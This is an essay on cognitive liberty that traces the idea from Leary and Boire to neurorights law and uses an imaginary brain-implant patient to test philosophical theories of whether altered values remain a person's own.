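# Cognitive liberty: can technologies that augment the mind take away control over one's own thoughts and values?

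## What cognitive liberty means and where the idea came from

Cognitive liberty is the claimed right of each person to control their own mental processes. It includes both the freedom to alter one's own mind, whether by drug, device or meditation, and the freedom from having others alter it. Some lawyers prefer the term mental self-determination. No international human rights treaty lists it as a separate right, and its supporters disagree about how far it should extend. They now invoke it in disputes over drug laws, brain implants and the design of software.

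A single device can affect both halves. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, discuss a woman known in the literature as Patient R, whose brain implant warned her of seizures and so gave her some control over her epilepsy. She came to feel that the implant belonged to her, and when she had to give it up against her will, she spoke of losing "a part of me". The implant had let her do more, but it had also made her dependent on hardware that others could take away. In some trials, participants agree in writing before surgery to have the device removed when the study ends. Zhao and Lin accept that this consent can be valid when given, but they argue that nobody can know beforehand what living with the device will be like, so doctors should ask again before removing it. One case cannot show how often people become this attached to an implant, and the paper does not estimate it.

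### From psychedelic drugs to software

The belief that the mind is a person's own domain is much older than neurotechnology. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) begins with John Milton's 1634 play, in which a captive in an enchanted chair tells her captor that he cannot touch the freedom of her mind. Milton could treat the mind as a last refuge because no one had the means to access it. Ienca and Andorno argue that, with brain imaging and neural engineering, it is no longer safe to assume the mind is out of reach.

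Timothy Leary, a psychologist who left Harvard in 1963 and campaigned for the use of LSD, offered two commandments for what he called the molecular age: "Thou shalt not alter the consciousness of thy fellow man" and "Thou shalt not prevent thy fellow man from altering his own consciousness". They already contain both halves of cognitive liberty, the freedom to change one's own mind and protection from having others change it. In Leary's *The Politics of Ecstasy* (1968), an essay written with Richard Alpert describes a "fifth freedom" to expand one's own consciousness, which no authority may deny "without due cause". The essay compares psychedelic drugs to the motor car and suggests that users will need training and a licence. Leary also applied the first commandment, condemning psychiatrists who gave LSD to research subjects without telling them what would happen. However, the book's assurances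 about safety are those of a campaigner, and the argument relies heavily on them, because if "due cause" can override the freedom, its extent depends on how much harm the drugs do.

The phrase "cognitive liberty" came from Richard Glen Boire, a lawyer, and Wrye Sententia, a neuroethicist, who together ran the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, a small American non-profit. In *On Cognitive Liberty*, a series of essays from around 2000, Boire tried to derive the right from existing American freedoms. He argued that speech means little if a government can shape or forbid the thinking that comes before it, so the legal protection of speech must extend to the consciousness behind it. He then applied the argument to drugs, comparing the US schedule of controlled substances, which listed seventeen "hallucinogens" in 1970, to the Catholic Church's old index of forbidden books. He saw the war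 on drugs as really a war on "mental states". The comparison with banned books is only partly convincing, because a government may ban a drug for damaging the body or leading to accidents, and neither reason applies to a book. Boire limits his claim to people who otherwise obey the law, which partly addresses the concern about crime but not the one about health.

The same essays are more cautious about the other half of the right. Because the senses feed the brain all the time, cognitive liberty "cannot mean cognitive isolation". Boire considers a talk with a friend that changes your life, an advertisement, an advertisement disguised as part of a television programme, and a twelve-year-old on Ritalin largely because a teacher has "diagnosed" an attention disorder. He writes that whether any of these violates cognitive liberty depends on "how finely one calibrates" it. Only extreme cases are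 clear, such as MK-Ultra, the programme in which the CIA gave LSD to Americans without their knowledge, or an imaginary law that orders monthly injections of sedatives for every citizen. Most of the technologies now in dispute are less clear-cut.

*Neuroethical Considerations* (Sententia, 2004) widened the discussion from psychedelics to other technologies that affect or monitor thinking. It defined cognitive liberty as "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and ..." (quoted in *On Neurorights*, Ienca, 2021). In practice, this meant that people who endanger no one should not be forced to use drugs or technologies that act on the brain, and that people who harm no one else should be allowed to use them. In a later talk, Sententia (2007) spoke of protecting "the future Amish", people who would want to live without neurotechnology after their neighbours had adopted it.

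The German jurist Jan Christoph Bublitz gave the idea a more exact legal form in 2013. Bestgen, in *Neurolaw*, quotes his central formula, "the right to alter one's mental states with the help of neurotools", to which Bublitz added the right to refuse to do so. *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, takes a broader formula from the same chapter by Bublitz, a right to determine for oneself what is on and in one's mind. The broader formula could cover a targeted advertisement, which is hardly a neurotool but does put something on a person's mind. In 2014 Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed making severe interference with another's mind a crime, so that the right would apply against private persons and companies as well as the state.

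Most general readers met the term through *The Battle for Your Brain*, a 2023 book by Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University. Farahany had earlier examined how the US constitutional protections against searches and self-incrimination apply to evidence from the brain. Her version of the idea combines mental privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination, and Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Cognitive Liberty* applies it to AI systems as well as to neural data. That entry mistakenly credits Farahany with coining the term, which Boire and Sententia were using some twenty years earlier.

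Over these decades the emphasis moved from the freedom to alter one's own mind to protection from interference by others. Leary and Boire wrote mainly against governments that kept people from altering their own minds. *Law, neuroscience, and authenticity by design* (Popa Tache and Sararu, 2026), which is about personalised content and manipulative interfaces, defines cognitive liberty as freedom from outside interference, manipulation or monitoring without consent. This definition leaves out the freedom to experiment on oneself. The change is understandable, since consumer devices and personalised software give companies an influence over daily life that Leary did not have to consider. But anyone who considers only protection from interference will miss a conflict between the two freedoms. A ban on a stimulant may protect students who would feel pressured to take it, but it also takes a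 choice away from those who want it.

### Four rights that people often confuse

Cognitive liberty overlaps with three other protections, and the differences are easiest to see in cases where little else goes wrong.

Freedom of thought is the established human right to form and hold thoughts and beliefs without compulsion. Suppose a government jails a woman for a faith she has always professed openly. It violates this right by punishing her for her belief, even though it has uncovered no secret, done nothing to her brain, and not changed what she believes.

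Mental privacy is protection against others learning one's mental states. An employer who secretly uses a worker's headset signal to detect when her attention drifts, and then does nothing with the result, has violated her mental privacy without changing how she thinks. Ienca describes the proposed right as also covering conclusions drawn from behaviour and other indirect signs. Mental privacy also helps protect freedom of thought in practice. The historian J. B. Bury observed early in the twentieth century that no one can stop a person from thinking as he chooses so long as he conceals what he thinks.

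The third protection, mental integrity, guards against certain changes to a person's mind made without their consent. A man who slips a sedative into a colleague's drink violates it, even though he neither learns the colleague's thoughts nor punishes an opinion. Scholars disagree about how much else the term covers. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) defines it as a right against certain kinds of non-consensual interference with the mind. Popa Tache and Sararu tie it more closely to the brain and to intrusive technology. A manipulative app might count as a violation under the wider definition, but it is much harder to include under the narrower one because the app works through the screen.

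The sedative also breaches cognitive liberty, since the half of cognitive liberty that protects people from interference is largely the same as mental integrity. The other half is the freedom to change how one's own mind works. Suppose a healthy adult wants to take a drug that sharpens memory and harms nobody else, but the state forbids it. No one has read her mind, changed it against her wishes or punished her for an opinion. If the ban wrongs her, it is because she has a claim over how she thinks as well as what she thinks. Boire would call the ban an attack on freedom of thought itself, while critics can reply that she is still free to believe whatever she likes.

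### What the technologies do

Four kinds of technology are meant to improve how people think, feel or decide. One is drugs, such as caffeine and the prescription medicines Ritalin and Prozac, which change the chemical signalling between nerve cells. They can alter wakefulness, attention or mood, but they do not give a person a particular belief.

Brain stimulation uses electricity or magnetism instead. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through the head. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) briefly excites a small region of the brain with a magnetic field. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends current to a chosen spot through electrodes surgically implanted in the brain.

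A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain signals and turns them into commands or information. The user may have to imagine a movement or attend to one of several items on a screen. Zhao and Lin also distinguish passive interfaces, which measure ongoing brain activity without requiring the user to do anything, and these come closest to surveillance. Electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Surgeons can also place electrodes on or in the brain.

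AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft text and give advice in ordinary language. Any influence they have on a person comes through sight and hearing, as a book's or a friend's does, rather than through direct contact with the nervous system. Unlike a book, an assistant can adapt its answer to the reader.

These families of technology are at very different stages of adoption in late 2026. Drugs and AI assistants are part of everyday life. DBS is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease and some other disorders. Ienca and Andorno already described a consumer market in tDCS devices and in EEG headsets for gaming and self-monitoring in 2017.

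Implanted BCIs have only just begun to move beyond research. In March 2026 China approved NEO, a system for people whose spinal cord injuries have impaired their hands, after trials in about three dozen people. Zhao and Lin call it the first invasive BCI that any country has approved for clinical use. On 13 July, according to Fudan University's *World's First* (2026), surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted NEO for the first time since its approval. The patient had lost much of their grip in a car accident ten years before. The electrodes lie outside the membrane around the brain. Software infers from their signals that the patient intends to move the hand, and an external device helps the patient grip.

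American implants remain experimental. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* in November 2026 that US regulators had cleared Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. By then, more than thirty people had taken part in Neuralink's work. Paradromics, also American, began human trials this year of an implant that turns intended speech into digital communication. All these systems aim to restore abilities lost to illness or injury, so they offer little direct evidence about enhancing healthy people.

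### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Engineers distinguish between reading brain activity, which means recording it and drawing conclusions from it, and writing, which means changing it. EEG headsets and the NEO implant are used for reading, while drugs, tDCS, TMS and DBS are used for writing. Reading mainly threatens mental privacy and writing mainly threatens mental integrity, so a rule that deals well with one threat may do nothing about the other.

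People can easily overestimate how well researchers can read thoughts from brain activity. In an experiment that Ienca and Andorno describe, volunteers secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers, and researchers identified the choice from brain activity 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The result shows that a concealed intention can leave a detectable trace, but the researchers were distinguishing between two options they had fixed in advance, not following a person's free train of thought.

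The distinction is also less clear in practice. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports on a stroke patient whose implant stimulated the brain to help recovery and also let the patient control a computer. A device that only reads brain activity can also influence its user. Ienca and Andorno describe a system NASA and Jaguar were developing that would monitor a driver's brainwaves and shake the steering wheel or pedals when concentration lapsed. It might prevent accidents, but it would also, at least in theory, let a third party eavesdrop on the driver's state of mind. AI assistants do not fit the scheme, since they neither record from the brain nor stimulate it, but they can infer a good deal from what people type and may change what those people think.

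Knowing what a device does to the brain is therefore not enough to tell whether its user stays in control. Patient R's implant recorded her brain activity, and the harm she described came from losing the implant. If every mind forms under the influence of others, what does it mean to control one's own? Which influences take that control away, and which only inform or persuade? Do the drugs, stimulators, interfaces and assistants that people use today influence them in ways that take it away?

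## When a thought or value counts as a person's own

Parents, teachers, friends and chance shape everyone's mind. The American philosopher John Christman starts from this fact in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). A theory of autonomy, or self-government, therefore has to distinguish influences that undermine autonomy from those that don't. Christman's later *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* divides autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence includes rationality, self-control and reasonably accurate information. Authenticity means that the values a person acts on are really her own. A brain implant could leave someone fully competent and still raise doubts about authenticity.

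An imaginary case helps to compare the main theories. Ana, a lawyer who often loses her temper with her children, chooses an implant to become more patient, and it works. A year later she also cares much less about becoming a partner in her firm, a goal she had pursued for fifteen years. Neither she nor her surgeon expected this, but she says she is glad about the change. Is her new attitude to the partnership her own? Different theories base the answer on whether she approves of the change, how it came about, whether she can respond to reasons, or how it fits into the story of her life.

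### Approving of one's own desires

The best-known test comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* contrasts this unwilling addict with a "wanton", Frankfurt's term for someone who acts on his desires without caring which of them moves him. The unwilling addict does care, and he does not endorse his craving, meaning that he does not approve of it on reflection.

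In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) describes a father who suddenly, for no apparent reason, feels a desire to kill the son he loves. The desire is real, but Frankfurt denies that the man wants to kill his son or has even a weak reason to do it. For Frankfurt, a desire becomes a person's own when he accepts it as representing what he wants, even if he does so with weary resignation. It does not matter whether he caused the desire. Frankfurt writes that "what counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves", not how we came to be in our present situation.

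By this standard, Ana's indifference is hers because she accepts it. It would stop being hers if she found it alien, wanted her old drive back and tried hard to work as she used to. The implant's role in the change doesn't affect whether the indifference is hers.

Critics soon asked why a desire about a desire should have this authority. If Ana's approval is only another attitude, perhaps she needs a further attitude approving of that one, and so on without end. Frankfurt first answered that a person can stop the series with a decisive commitment. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Gary Watson called this stopping point arbitrary in 1975, and that Frankfurt later admitted his account of it had been "terribly obscure". Frankfurt came to rely on wholeheartedness instead. A person is wholehearted about a desire when she endorses it without reservations and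 has no urge to change. This ends the regress, but it makes ownership of a desire depend heavily on contentment, which a device might produce directly.

A person's considered judgement can also be the less authentic part of them. In Christman's example from Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue and breaks into cold sweats at the thought of her leaving. But he is still married to someone else, and when he reflects on his feelings, he tells himself that they are only a friend's concern for a relative. His jealousy is a better guide to what he cares about than this mistaken explanation. If Ana's gladness is like Jude's explanation, we may learn more about what she cares about from an occasional pang when a colleague makes partner than from what she says.

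Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, also held that people are autonomous only when they endorse, or identify with, the influences that motivate them. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) added procedural conditions on how they come to do so. In a later formula, quoted by Vice (1999) in *Personal Autonomy*, he required that no influence "make the process of identification in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin placed no limit on what the person ends up wanting, so he could not object merely because Ana now wants less. He would need to know whether the implant had affected her judgement of the change. Her new attitude is her own if the implant steadied her temper and left her able to think clearly about her career, but not if it lifted her mood so much that she would have been glad of almost anything. Vice argues that a person can satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions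 and still lack autonomy. The word "alien" is part of the difficulty, since it comes close to assuming what the theory should explain.

### When a device produces the approval as well

Alfred Mele, an American philosopher of action, devised the cases that most strongly challenge endorsement as a test of whether a value is one's own. In *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, De Marco (2021) retells one about two fathers. Pat is a mediocre father who feels guilty about it and spends years making himself a devoted one. The other father is selfish and, on reflection, content to be so. While the selfish father sleeps, scientists implant many of Pat's values in him and erase his competing values. He wakes up surprised at how much he cares about his daughter. After considering his new priorities, he embraces them wholeheartedly and takes out a large loan to pay for her first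 year at college.

At the moment of decision, the two men are alike in everything Frankfurt asks about. Most readers still feel that Pat chose freely and that the altered father did not. The altered father examined his new values, but he judged them by other values the scientists had installed in the same operation. His approval was therefore also a product of the operation, and can't show that the new values are his own. Endorsement works well as a test when a device changes one desire and leaves the person's standards alone, but it is uninformative when the device changes those standards too.

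Frankfurt accepted the consequence. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* presents his position as the hardest of the "hard-line" responses. On this view, where a person's motives came from does not affect how freely he acts or how autonomous his choice is. Ordinary cases give this view some support. Some new parents and religious converts report radical changes in what they care about, which they neither foresaw nor controlled, and few people would say that their later decisions belong to somebody else.

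Another defence is that readers excuse the victim because they blame the scientists. To test this, De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a gentle woman whose values are transformed overnight by an electromagnetic storm. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour and does so. If Natalie also seems not to be responsible, the presence of a villain doesn't explain why these cases are troubling. This matters for implants because nobody intends a side effect such as Ana's loss of ambition.

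These cases were built to test moral responsibility, however, and a person might be responsible for an act without being autonomous in it. De Marco and Cyr report that the philosopher John Martin Fischer thinks readers who hesitate to hold manipulated people responsible are responding to a loss of autonomy, and that responsibility does not require autonomy. *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, a commentary on Mele's work, argues that a sudden reversal of someone's values may reduce the blame they deserve without removing it. On either view, the altered father could still have a complaint about what the scientists did to him, even if he must repay the loan.

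### How the attitude came about

If two people can be alike now and differ in autonomy, the difference must lie in their pasts. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's original test, which concerned how a desire developed. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. The test also requires that nothing prevented her from reflecting, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

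In Christman's later version, whether a trait is a person's own depends on how she would now feel about it if she knew its history. It fails the test if she would feel deeply alienated from it, meaning that she would want to be rid of it and feel constrained by it as if from outside. Suppose that a woman is a devoted revolutionary only because kidnappers once tortured her, and that she has suppressed the memory. If she would disavow her commitment on learning this, her autonomy is in question. Christman allows that a person need not approve of everything in a trait's history, so someone may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept the person it made her. This standard is easier to meet than Frankfurt's wholehearted approval, since people can live with parts of themselves that they do not much admire.

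Ana could fail the 1991 test and pass the later version. Suppose that her ambition faded gradually, and that in the third month she would have noticed if anyone had asked. She still wanted the partnership then, and might well have told her surgeon to adjust the settings. If so, she fails the 1991 test. A year on, she can learn exactly how the current affected her motivation and feel no wish to reverse it, so she may pass the later one. But Christman excludes reflection under distorting influences, such as drugs that prevent settled concentration. If the implant makes her unable to feel dissatisfied, her lack of alienation does not show that she passes. Her acceptance would also not count if she would reject the change on learning, for instance, that the manufacturer had tuned the device to keep its customers content.

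Mele and several others focus on bypassing, which means changing someone's attitudes without giving them a chance to reason about the change. De Marco thinks it is too strict to say that nobody acts freely on an attitude acquired this way unless they arranged or consented to the process. Indigestion, a spike in blood sugar or a chance remark may change what we want without our judging the change, and it would be absurd to say that each of them takes away our freedom. The change has to be significant, and theorists disagree about how to measure that. Possible measures are the number of attitudes affected, how central they are to the person, and how hard they are to resist or revise.

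Mele's own condition is narrower still. Roughly, a person does not do something freely if four things are true. For years, his values ruled out even wanting to do it, and he was responsible for having those values. A recent bypassing that he did not consent to then radically changed them, and his new values leave him no real alternative. The selfish father meets every part of this condition. Ana does not, because she agreed to the operation, her change was gradual, and her old values never ruled out wanting to turn down a partnership. But Mele's condition identifies only some of the people who are not free, so failing to meet it does not prove that Ana is free.

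Ana consented to the implant and to becoming more patient, but no one mentioned her career. De Marco quotes a stricter version of this kind of view from Bublitz and Merkel (2009), in *Autonomy and Authenticity of Enhanced Personality Traits*, which holds that attitudes from direct interventions are authentic only if people arranged the interventions themselves and foresaw the results. Under that formula, Ana's patience is authentic but her indifference to her career is not, though it would be if she had been warned about it before surgery. De Marco, writing about compulsory brain treatments for offenders, also argues that unintended side effects count in the same way as intended effects. A drug given to increase empathy might also change someone's taste in films, and if that change were large enough, it could affect how freely they choose what to watch.

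### Making room for upbringing

A test based on how a person acquired their values can easily exclude too much. Parents give their children a language, often a religion, and a sense of what is shameful, long before the children can assess any of it. If autonomy required consent to every formative influence, nobody would be autonomous, because small children have no settled values on which to base their consent.

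Mele avoids this result by stating his requirement negatively. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* (2020) explains that he requires only that a person's values lack certain wrong kinds of past, not that they have the right kind. The scientists overrode a grown man's capacity to assess his values and erased values he had held for years. A parent who teaches a toddler to share does neither. Christman looks instead at the effect on later reflection. He considers a strict childhood compatible with autonomy, but not an education that severely limits a person's chance to raise questions and reach fairly independent conclusions. An upbringing can therefore fail his test, as an implant can. I see no reason to consider this a defect, since it is hard to explain why an implant should be worse than a lifetime of enforced ignorance.

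Theories that rely on bypassing also face harder cases. In one of Mele's examples, which De Marco and Cyr also discuss, a goddess creates a fertilised egg, knowing from the laws of nature that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular act thirty years later. Many people judge that Ernie is not responsible for the act. But the goddess finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass, so his development looks like anyone else's. Someone who thinks autonomy depends on how a person acquired their values must either accept that Ernie is as autonomous as anyone else or find some other fault in his origins.

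### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person has control when the process behind her action responds to reasons. She must be able to recognise a good reason to act differently, and to act on it. Suppose a former client offers Ana work she would once have loved. If she weighs the offer fairly, and would take it if her family needed the money or the cause were important enough, her indifference comes from a judgement that still responds to reasons. If she can list the advantages but no reason of any strength could move her, she has lost control in this respect, even if she is happy to be indifferent.

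This test can detect damage even when the person is content. But it can miss a well-designed manipulation that leaves the capacity to respond to reasons intact. The altered father responds to reasons as well as Pat does. De Marco and Cyr describe a case by Derk Pereboom in which neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason more selfishly just before he decides to kill someone. Plum still responds to reasons, but the scientists have determined which reasons will influence him most.

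Fischer therefore adds a requirement about the past. A person must have had "a reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter a new attitude through her character and practical reasoning. De Marco asks what makes an opportunity fair, since the altered father had a little time to consider his new values before he decided to take out the loan, but those implanted values guided his thinking throughout. De Marco contrasts him with Judith, whose manipulators implant only a powerful desire to punch a friend. Given time to reflect, Judith can judge the desire by standards the manipulators didn't alter. She can act on it freely if she keeps it on that basis, but if she rejects it, she needs a chance to remove it or learn to resist it. A year gives Ana plenty of time, but it helps her only if the implant left enough of her old outlook in place.

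### Fitting a change into a life

Narrative accounts start from a person's understanding of her life as a story. Leuenberger (2021) explains in *Losing Meaning* that winning a tennis tournament means something particular to a woman who has trained for it all her life and hopes to turn professional. A list of her muscle contractions would leave out that meaning. On these accounts, a trait belongs to a person when it has an intelligible place in her story.

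Leuenberger thinks that critics of brain interventions have worried too much about whether a person's life story stays coherent. "I became calmer because the current changed my brain" is coherent, but it doesn't connect the change to the person's beliefs and intentions, so it gives the change no personal meaning. That can be a relief, as when someone realises that he was angry only because he was hungry, but it can also hurt. Leuenberger discusses Sam, who lost rough edges he had cultivated for years when he took Prozac for depression, and then came to see them as symptoms of illness. Whether someone shifts to a biochemical explanation depends partly on how fast the change happens, how visible its cause is and how far the patient takes part in it.

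Ana might say that once she stopped shouting at her children, she enjoyed their company, and the partnership no longer seemed worth her evenings. On that account, her indifference to the partnership is her own. But suppose her ambition returns within an hour whenever the device's battery runs down, and disappears again when she recharges it. Her explanation would then be very hard to believe, and she might begin to see her contentment as something the device does to her.

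A satisfying story can be false. The altered father believes he grew tired of his selfish ways, and this story gives his new values a meaningful place in his life, but it never happened. Marya Schechtman, who developed one of the leading narrative accounts, requires a person's story to fit the facts. Her requirement rules out the father's story, but applying it means asking again how he really changed.

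### The earlier self or the later self

Before the operation, Ana would probably have been dismayed to learn that she would give up on the partnership. Now she is glad she did. Both judgements are sincere and rest on the values she held at the time. The question is which judgement should count.

The American philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem prominent in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about most. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that they love it and would never go back, but becoming vampires has changed their tastes. A person who is still human cannot imagine the new life well enough to know how good it would be for her, and she may value it very differently after the change than she does now. Paul concludes that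 people cannot make such choices rationally by imagining each outcome and comparing them, but can instead decide whether they want to discover who they will become. This account fits Ana poorly, because she wanted a particular improvement rather than the discovery of a new self.

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in 2015 that imagination is not the only source of evidence, since a person can also rely on what others report about the experience, as she does in many other decisions. Reports from earlier patients would have helped Ana, especially if they had mentioned ambition. But if the implant tends to make people pleased with its effects, their reports would be biased in its favor, and collecting more of them would not correct the bias.

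Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's decision as if it belonged to a group of their past, present and future selves, and gives weight to the values of each. On this view, the later Ana's values don't prevail simply because they are the most recent. The view leaves open how much weight each self deserves, and it becomes doubtful when a device has shaped one of the selves. If a manufacturer could secure approval by creating a contented future self, giving that self's values a lot of weight would reward the manufacturer for manipulation.

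Elizabeth Harman showed in 2009 why later gladness is weak evidence that a choice was right, even without any manipulation. A teenager who has a child may be glad of it for the rest of her life because she loves that child, but it does not follow that having a baby at that age was the better choice. Her attachment is reasonable, and it results from the decision she is judging. Ana's gladness may likewise show that her present life is good without showing that she was right to risk her old aims.

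Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) suggests treating Ana's two changes separately. People often work towards values they only partly understand, as when a student takes a music course to learn to love music. Ana was doing something similar with patience. She saw some of its worth beforehand and wanted to see more, so her later appreciation of it completes a project she began. She had not set out to care less about her work.

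The most promising way to settle the second change is to look for a value that the implant did not alter. De Marco borrows an idea from Mele and imagines the altered father a year later. The man had always valued his own happiness above everything, and the scientists did not change that. Over the year he learns that nothing makes him happier than his children's welfare, so he embraces his new values for the sake of an old one. If Ana had always put her children before her career, and now finds that the partnership was keeping her from them, she has a reason for her gladness that her earlier self could recognise. She lacks such a reason if she can point only to the calm that the implant gives her. De Marco concedes that no defender of bypassing views has fully explained how people as thoroughly altered as the father regain their freedom. In practice it may also be hard to tell which values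 a device has left unchanged. Switching Ana's implant off for a week would show what she wants without the current, but not which set of wants is really hers.

### A right to gain control of one's thoughts

Although the implant can threaten authenticity, augmentation can also support it, because people often have poor control over their minds even without a device. Frankfurt compares obsessive thoughts and wild impulses to physical tics because they occur in a person without expressing what he thinks or wants. A device that reduced them would help him act on the desires he endorses. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2014), in *Autonomy and enhancement*, point out that people who object to enhancement on grounds of autonomy overlook the possibility of enhancing autonomy itself.

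Dore-Horgan and Douglas (2026), in *Thinking What We Want*, argue that people have a moral right to seek control over their own thoughts, and that others have a duty not to obstruct them. Their examples include people troubled by their thoughts, such as a former smoker who thinks of cigarettes whenever he smells smoke and a woman with intrusive memories of a mugging. Meditation and cognitive behavioural therapy already help some people with such thoughts. In future, an implant might detect an intrusive thought as it forms and block it at the user's request. Dore-Horgan and Douglas leave aside whether anyone must pay to help others gain this control.

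Their argument starts from the claim that people have a powerful interest in controlling their own minds. Some theories of wellbeing treat this control as good in itself. Others hold that wellbeing consists in pleasant experiences or satisfied desires, which control helps people to obtain. The argument then adds the principle that people have a right to acquire control over anything that is personal to them and that they have a powerful interest in controlling. In the case of the body, most people accept that adults may use contraception or have a vasectomy, because fertility matters greatly to them and is their own business. Thoughts matter at least as much and are at least as personal, so the same right should extend to them.

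The claim about interests is convincing for the smoker and the mugging victim, who know what they want to be rid of and why. It is weaker when the means of control might alter the desires that the control is supposed to serve. Ana gained control over her temper but may have lost some over her ambitions, and showing that control is valuable is not enough to settle whether she was better off overall. The comparison with the body is also inexact, because an implant may change a person's judgement of the implant, while a vasectomy does not change a man's judgement of the vasectomy. These problems do not show that the state should have stopped Ana, but they suggest that the right must include honest information about side effects, and a way to reverse them, if it is to protect people's control over their minds.

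Dore-Horgan and Douglas illustrate the limits of the right with three examples. Jon wants to train his brain to resist evidence of global warming. Iris wants a pill to restore racist attitudes that friendly contact with Black colleagues has begun to weaken. Henry wants an implant to block his memory of assaulting a woman, so that he will not feel obliged to apologise. In their view, none of them has a right to the technology, at least where there is overwhelming evidence of how they would use it, because each would be failing in a duty to other people. Iris and Henry would be failing to respect others, and Jon would be failing to form his beliefs in ways likely to reach the truth, which a community of people who learn from one another depends on.

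Dore-Horgan and Douglas answer the objection that private thoughts harm nobody by arguing that we may have to tolerate a racist belief without having to tolerate an attempt to acquire one. A person often cannot help what he already believes, and altering his brain by force would intrude on him far more than refusing him a pill. The distinction is plausible for Iris, but Jon's case has much wider implications. Many people avoid news that might unsettle them, and if a duty to seek the truth removes their protection, others may interfere with much ordinary self-deception. Dore-Horgan and Douglas partly answer this worry by noting that the law may protect access to false speech for other reasons, such as the value of open discussion. They do not explain how anyone could gather overwhelming evidence of what Jon intends to do inside his own head without invading his mental privacy.

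They also consider whether these people have the right but stronger considerations outweigh it. They prefer the view that the right never applied, because nobody seems to owe Jon an apology or compensation for thwarting him. This is weak support, since a person may feel no need to apologise for overriding a right when the reasons for doing so were very good. The choice matters in practice because, if Jon does have a right, whoever blocks him must justify it each time.

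The right also covers less than Boire wanted when he defended the freedom to take psychedelics. Dore-Horgan and Douglas decline to apply their argument to illegal drugs, partly because some cause hallucinations or addiction, which users cannot control. Someone who takes LSD to let go of his thoughts exercises the freedom to alter his mind without trying to gain control over it.

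## Which influences violate a right over one's own mind

Ana agreed to her implant, though she did not foresee all its effects. A definition of a right over one's own mind must also cover what other people may do to that mind without asking. Ana's daughter can spoil her mood with one sentence at breakfast, a client can talk her out of an opinion she has held for years, and a radio station can leave a tune in her head all day. If she had a right against every influence on her mind, all three would violate it, and she would violate other people's rights whenever she spoke to them.

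In *Neurorights in question*, Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) object that some definitions of mental integrity are so broad that violations are everywhere, which trivialises the serious ones. A workable right must forbid only some influences, and its defenders disagree about how to decide which.

### Control, interference, harm and privacy

Writers on neurotechnology often claim that people are entitled to "mastery" of their mental states or "full control" over them. Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023) examined this claim in *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*. Taken literally, it implies that people normally select their thoughts and that a device could take this power away. Nobody has this power, because to choose a thought before having it, a person would need to know its content, and so would already be thinking it. Beliefs and desires are no easier to command, since a hungry man cannot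 decide to feel full. Bublitz and Merkel, who defended a right to mental self-determination in 2014, similarly conceded that people cannot concentrate as they wish or remember everything they want to.

Perhaps control means only that a person's thoughts come from her own mind, without interference from others. Zohny and colleagues compare two factories in which neither owner controls each item produced. The first owner chooses her own raw materials. Outsiders choose the second owner's materials or tamper with what she makes, so she has clearly lost something. But no mind resembles the first factory, since upbringing, reading and conversation supply most of what people think with.

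Zohny and colleagues argue that a right against only harmful interference would still be too broad. They imagine someone whose loved one sincerely tells him that he is a disappointment. The words may devastate him, and it may be wrong to say them, but that doesn't mean he had a right never to hear them. The same is true of bad news, or of a film that leaves someone miserable for a week.

Privacy does not define the right either. Suppose that religious extremists scan a captive's brain to find out whether he has really converted or is pretending in order to survive. They wrong him, but the scan leaves his mental life intact. If fear of the scan drives him to try to believe sincerely, they wrong him further, by putting pressure on his beliefs rather than by reading them.

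### Through the senses or around them

Bublitz and Merkel classify influences by how they reach the brain. An indirect intervention is a stimulus that a person sees, hears, smells or feels and then processes psychologically, even if she never consciously notices it. All conversation is indirect in this sense. A direct intervention, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain some other way. Its effect comes from a physical or chemical reaction, whereas the effect of an indirect intervention depends on what the person perceives.

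The route an influence takes into the mind is supposed to matter because it affects how much control the person keeps. Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, describes this control as a scale. People have the most control over what they consciously perceive, because they can question a claim before it changes what they believe. They have less control over stimuli they process without noticing, and the least over drugs and brain stimulation, which present no claim to question. Bublitz therefore considers interventions that bypass mental control especially troublesome.

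The distinction between direct and indirect influences misclassifies some cases. A subliminal image counts as indirect because it enters through the eyes, but the viewer cannot question it because it appears too briefly to notice. Bublitz and Merkel list an online shop's use of subliminal images among the interferences that worry them, along with a restaurant that spikes its drinks to increase customers' appetites. So even they treat a direct route as a sign that someone has lost control, not as what makes the influence wrong.

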